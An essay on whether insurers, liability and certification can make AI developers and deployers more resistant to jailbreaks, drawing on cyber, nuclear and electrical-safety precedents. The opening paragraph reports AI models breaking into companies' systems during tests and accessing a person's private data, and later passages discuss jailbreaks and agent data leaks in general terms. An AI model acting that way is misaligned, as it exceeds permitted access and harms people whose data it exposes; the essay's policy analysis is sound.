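Outsiders have little chance to change this. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, one of them accessed an individual's personal information, according to Mills. No user had jailbroken the models, but like a victim of a jailbreak, the person had no contract to renegotiate or subscription to cancel. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. That would inform outsiders, but they still couldn't pay for a safer model.

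Some customers would even pay for less protection. A security company, for example, may want a model that agrees to more hacking requests. A developer that tightens its filters to protect the public might lose revenue from these customers, on top of paying for the improvement.

Developers' own safety policies fill part of this gap for weapons and other catastrophic misuse. Business customers have a reason to pay for protection against leaks and unauthorised payments. Neither does as much to address fraud against strangers, which is too small to be the main concern of policies on catastrophic risk and mostly costs the developer's customers nothing. These incentives may be one reason models are often easier to jailbreak outside the most heavily defended areas.

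## Whether insurers make the insured safer

An insurer that pays for a loss has a financial reason to prevent it, so insurers might supply some of the pressure for robustness that customers and courts don't. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, 2012) makes the general case, comparing insurers to regulators because both have to estimate how likely a harm is and which precautions are worth their cost. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover reckless ones, pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. US car insurers, for instance, developed crash tests long before the government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

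Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have helped policyholders avoid lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a retention shouldn't count as regulation by the insurer, because it is the part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured.

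Trout tries to work out when each side is right. Trout and three of the colleagues who co-wrote the blueprint work for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. Two of those colleagues, Dattani and Kvist, founded the company. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurance can reward safer AI as it once rewarded safer building in Philadelphia. AIUC would gain customers if governments accepted these arguments.

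### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

Trout first asks how careful a company would be without insurance. If it already took every worthwhile precaution, insurance could only maintain or reduce its level of care. Insurers can improve matters only if something has distorted the company's choices, for example if it couldn't pay for a large loss or its managers underestimate rare disasters. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which the insurer's prevention efforts counteract. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, Trout calls the outcome a "net regulatory effect".

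Suppose a startup with $500,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance per year of causing a $3 million leak. A safeguard costing $8,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $15,000 in losses a year. But the startup can't lose more than $500,000, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $2,500 a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the startup buy it? |
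|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2,500 | No |
| Full cover at the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |
| Full cover at a premium equal to the expected loss | $15,000 | Yes |

The startup wouldn't choose the third arrangement unless a customer or a law required the insurance. It would pay $15,000 for cover and $8,000 for the safeguard to remove a risk that costs it an average of $5,000 a year.

Keeping passport details from its agent costs the travel company $10,000 a year and saves it $15,000. The company can afford to pay for a leak, so it already has a reason to keep this restriction. If an insurer covered the whole loss and charged the same premium with or without the restriction, the company would save $10,000 a year by lifting it, so insurance would make a leak more likely.

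Liability insurers have little reason to prevent harm that their customers don't have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) makes this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, which it criticises for suggesting that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear their costs. If the victims of fake airline notices can't recover anything from the travel company, its insurer loses nothing when the fraud succeeds.

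### What decides the balance

Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The premium on a small policy doesn't cover an engineer's visit, so the policyholder usually gets a standard form and little advice.

Insurance's effect on safety also depends on the size and frequency of losses. When losses are small and common, an insurer can sell limited cover and learn from the claims. When a single loss could ruin the insurer, it has to study the risk beforehand. Trout finds a similar pattern in research on pollution. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful.

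Competition can discourage insurers from investing in prevention, because a rival that paid nothing for an improvement can offer the safer customer a lower premium. Halving the attack success rate would save 10,000 customers like the travel company an average of $20,000 each in losses, or $200 million in total, every year. An insurer that achieved this by spending $50 million on research would recover the money within a year only if it insured at least a quarter of those customers. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses than competing insurers did.

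Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to be better at making their customers safer, as even Abraham and Schwarcz accept. Mutuals also tend to be better at this, because their customers own the insurer and keep the savings from prevention.

The law affects whether an insurer spends on safety or on lawyers. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, have concentrated on teaching them how to avoid being sued. Under negligence law, a company generally has to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. But courts often compare the company with the rest of its industry instead. Trout warns that an insurer covering a whole industry may therefore prefer low standards, because a better safeguard at one company could make all the others look negligent.

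Crime adds another difficulty, because insurance can attract criminals. Kidnappers may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom, and so may ransomware gangs. A company's defences may also just divert the attacker to another company.

### What cyber insurers failed to learn

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this never happened. By their account, cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but does little to strengthen their security.

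One reason was a lack of evidence about what works. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other incidents secret, and attackers adapted to new defences. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Trout attributes the excess losses mainly to the pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home, and points out that cyber insurance has otherwise been profitable. But the pandemic can't explain claims from 2019, and insurers can profit without making anyone safer.

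Insurers also struggled to tell well-protected companies from badly protected ones. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and still have old accounts without it. Thorough inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can go to a less demanding insurer. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, so better security often earned no discount.

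Companies often kept what they learned from an attack secret. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. The insurer may then lack the claims data it needs to decide which safeguards to require.

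In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) concedes that such secrecy is harmful. Trout answers the other criticisms by saying that insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, instead of relying only on annual questionnaires.

### The evidence in cyber insurers' favour

Multi-factor authentication is the best-known example of a safeguard that insurers helped to spread. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* says it became standard because insurers were nervous about cyber risk. Insurers did come to require it, but New York's financial regulator also began to require it in 2018, and a presidential order in 2021 required it of federal agencies. An insurer that requires it will also attract companies that already have it, while the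 rest may buy elsewhere. To measure the insurers' effect, researchers would need to know how many companies adopted it because of an insurer and whether their losses then fell.

Insurers were also late to promote security controls. Trout and colleagues think that earlier pressure from reinsurers and oversight bodies might have helped underwriters spread these controls sooner and lessened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021.

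As a second piece of evidence, Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The gap between the 25% of groups with the lowest ratios each year and the 25% with the highest was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims were surging. They take this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

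But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and the worst. Suppose all 20 groups were equally skilled and their loss ratios varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The best five would still have loss ratios about 53 points lower than the worst five on average. A standard deviation of about 30 points would produce the 2020 gap, and results vary more in a year with more large claims. A better test would be to pick the best insurers from one year's results and check how they did the next year. Trout and colleagues do mention that two insurers known for security services, Beazley and Corvus, report low loss ratios, which is some evidence of skill.

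A low loss ratio can also come from high prices. If two insurers each pay $4,000 per customer in claims, the one that charges $10,000 has a loss ratio of 40% and the one that charges $5,000 has a ratio of 80%, even though their customers are equally safe. An insurer can also lower its ratio by choosing safer customers, which protects its profits but doesn't prevent any attacks.

Drawing on a survey of German businesses, Trout and colleagues report that insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The tendency of safer companies to buy insurance isn't enough to explain the slower growth. If insured companies had been safer all along, their losses would have started lower but could still have grown as fast.

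But a change in who was insured could explain the difference. Suppose 90 of an insurer's customers each lose $10,000 a year and the other ten each lose $100,000. The average loss is $19,000. If the insurer drops those ten, the average falls to $10,000 although no company has become safer. Attackers may also have moved from insured companies to easier targets, which would slow the growth of insured companies' losses and speed up the growth of everyone else's. Trout and colleagues don't say whether the survey followed the same companies or measured both kinds of loss in the same way. The figure is consistent with insurers having helped, but it can't show how much.

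Trout cites a US car insurance study that separates selection from prevention. It looked at drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average when they signed up, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring started. Only that improvement counts as prevention. None of the three pieces of cyber evidence separates the two effects as clearly.

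### Electrical testing and nuclear inspection

Insurers have a stronger claim to have improved safety in some older industries. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories because they were worried about fires from electrical equipment. It wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Shops and insurers came to expect its mark, and building codes later required certified equipment.

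This worked partly because a manufacturer sells thousands of copies of the same design, so one test can cover them all, and a lamp doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A test of an AI model also applies to every copy of that version, but the next version may behave differently, and so may the same version with new tools.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and charges more when they find problems. Its safety ratings correlate with the US regulator's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety. Early nuclear insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, 50 times as often as a 1975 government study estimated. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure was more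 accurate.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded the institute to accredit staff, inspect one another's plants and share reports of incidents. The operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since become more than ten times rarer, according to Trout. Insurers can't take all the credit, since the government also tightened its rules after the accident. Unlike cyber insurers, nuclear insurers had a few large customers, clear liability rules, engineers who understood the technology, and little competition. The operators also knew that one bad accident could turn the public against them all.

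### Deployers' safeguards and developers' models

Jailbreaks have most of the features that made cyber risk difficult for insurers. Attackers adapt, models change within months, and there are few claims to learn from. Insurers' prospects of making the insured safer differ between businesses that use models and companies that train them.

| | Deployers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers for an insurer | Many, mostly small | Few, potentially very large |
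| Safeguards it could require | Limits on payments and data access, approvals, logs | Attack tests, deadlines for fixing reported jailbreaks |
| Main obstacle | Inspections can cost more than the expected loss | Little outside insurance, and little liability for ordinary leaks |

Insurers could probably improve deployers' safeguards without predicting the next jailbreak. For instance, they could require a payment limit in the travel company's software and check that the company has switched it on. Trout and colleagues recommend a "rule of two", which resembles Leung and colleagues' advice that an agent shouldn't have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the power to send information out. Like multi-factor authentication, this rule is simple enough for insurers to require of thousands of small customers.

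Making insured companies safer wouldn't always reduce the number of victims. If the travel company limits refunds, a dishonest traveller may try an uninsured competitor. Restricting access to passport details, however, would still protect the company's own guests if the attacker moved on to another company.

Premiums are less likely to influence the models themselves. An insurer could charge more for products built on easily jailbroken models, which would push customers towards more resistant ones. But if it sets premiums by revenue and industry, as cyber insurers mostly have, making a model harder to jailbreak doesn't lower customers' premiums, so the developer gains nothing that way. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding upstream failures from coverage, which would weaken the effect further because an insurer that doesn't pay for the developer's failures has little reason to care how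 often they happen.

Trout argues that even crude premiums help, because they rise as a company does more business and so discourage excessive activity. That might slow a developer that releases powerful models too quickly. It does little to prevent jailbreaks at the travel company, whose premium would rise with the number of conversations it handles, regardless of how safely it handles them.

### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

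Developers have bought little insurance, although they are the kind of customer that insurers inspect most carefully. Trout proposes making insurance compulsory and compares two ways to do this.

| | Version Trout rejects | Version Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | The few leading developers |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks |
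| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Self-insurance through a captive | Allowed | Banned |

In the first version, the biggest companies would insure themselves, and insurers would wait for claims instead of studying the risk. In the second, so much money would be at stake that an insurer would have to study the risk first.

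Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to offer much more than $500 million. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Developers could afford that, since it is roughly 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover, so Trout suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers don't.

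The premium alone might do little to improve safety. Safeguards that halved the 0.02% annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster would reduce expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $200,000 a year, so an insurer that based its discount on expected claims would offer almost nothing for them. The safety benefit would have to come from inspections and from conditions that a developer must meet to keep its cover.

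A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would be well placed to inspect its members. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do, and no single member would control its board. It could test models for jailbreaks before release and require members to fix reported weaknesses by a deadline. Unlike a buyer with one contract, it could also check whether a developer fixed weaknesses more slowly than its rivals.

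The nuclear comparison is weaker in other ways. AI developers compete for the same customers, while plant operators mostly don't, which makes it harder for developers to share their problems. A mutual's members might also agree on lax rules. Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that they would gain nothing by keeping the industry's standards low. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make customers pay higher prices for cover that duplicates the health insurance injured people often already have. This objection is weaker when someone loses savings to fraud, since few people insure against that.

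Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people oppose such limits, and cites a study that found little sign of insurers' influence on the major US liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. Private inspectors could also leave the government without expertise of its own. Trout accepts this, but notes that the threat of government action can keep inspectors honest.

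Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and reports directly. They admit that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers, including not knowing which safeguards work. A mutual limited to catastrophes would not cover the travel company's refunds or passport records. The company would benefit only if developers' defences against catastrophic misuse also protected ordinary products.

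### Sharing what incidents teach

Insurers can help make the insured safer by sharing claims data. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists access to confidential records of settled claims. The society used the records to develop better practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training must have contributed too, but the records helped the society identify which changes were worth making.

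AI insurers need to pool data because each has too few customers to learn much alone. To test whether restricting agents' access to data halves the yearly chance of a serious leak from, say, 4% to 2%, an insurer could choose at random which customers get help with the restriction. This would avoid the selection problem in the cyber evidence, but the insurer would need about 1,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Several insurers together could enroll that many sooner.

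Insurers usually keep claims data to themselves because it helps them price better than their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers gain less from doing this in AI, where data goes out of date in months. Shared data also loses value as it ages, so a database would have to record incidents quickly. They add that much AI data, such as how often a filter fails, is less sensitive than cyber data because it can't help attackers. This is less true of jailbreaks, since others could use a full description of a working attack to repeat it. A database could instead record the model version, the agent's permissions, the safeguards in use and the cost, and withhold the details of the attack until the developer has fixed the weakness.

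Voluntary reporting probably won't be enough, because companies and the lawyers their insurers hire have good reasons to hide failures. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, but a broader federal law on reporting cyber incidents didn't follow until 2022. They blame the delay on the belief that insurers would collect the data themselves. Trout and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also want governments to require reports of severe AI incidents.

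### Legal credit for certified safeguards

Lawmakers could reward safeguards directly by giving certified companies some protection in court. Trout and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to license independent bodies to test AI products, with the power to withdraw those licences. If a company were sued over a product that had passed, the court would start by presuming that the company had taken reasonable care. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on AI liability and insurance in the US, similarly suggests easing the rules for technology that is demonstrably safer. A certificate now rarely settles a negligence case in the US, although the records behind it can help a company defend itself.

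The effect on jailbreaks would depend on what the certificate measures. Suppose certification cut a company's chance of losing a lawsuit over a leak from 50% to 20%. Its expected liability would fall by 60% even if its agent leaked as often as before. A certificate based on paperwork could therefore make companies less careful. One based on strong, frequently updated attack tests would give them a reason to make their agents more robust, at least until the agents passed. AIUC would profit from a law that gave its certificates legal weight. Trout and colleagues themselves warn that lawmakers could lock in a standard that has little to do with risk or is easy to game.
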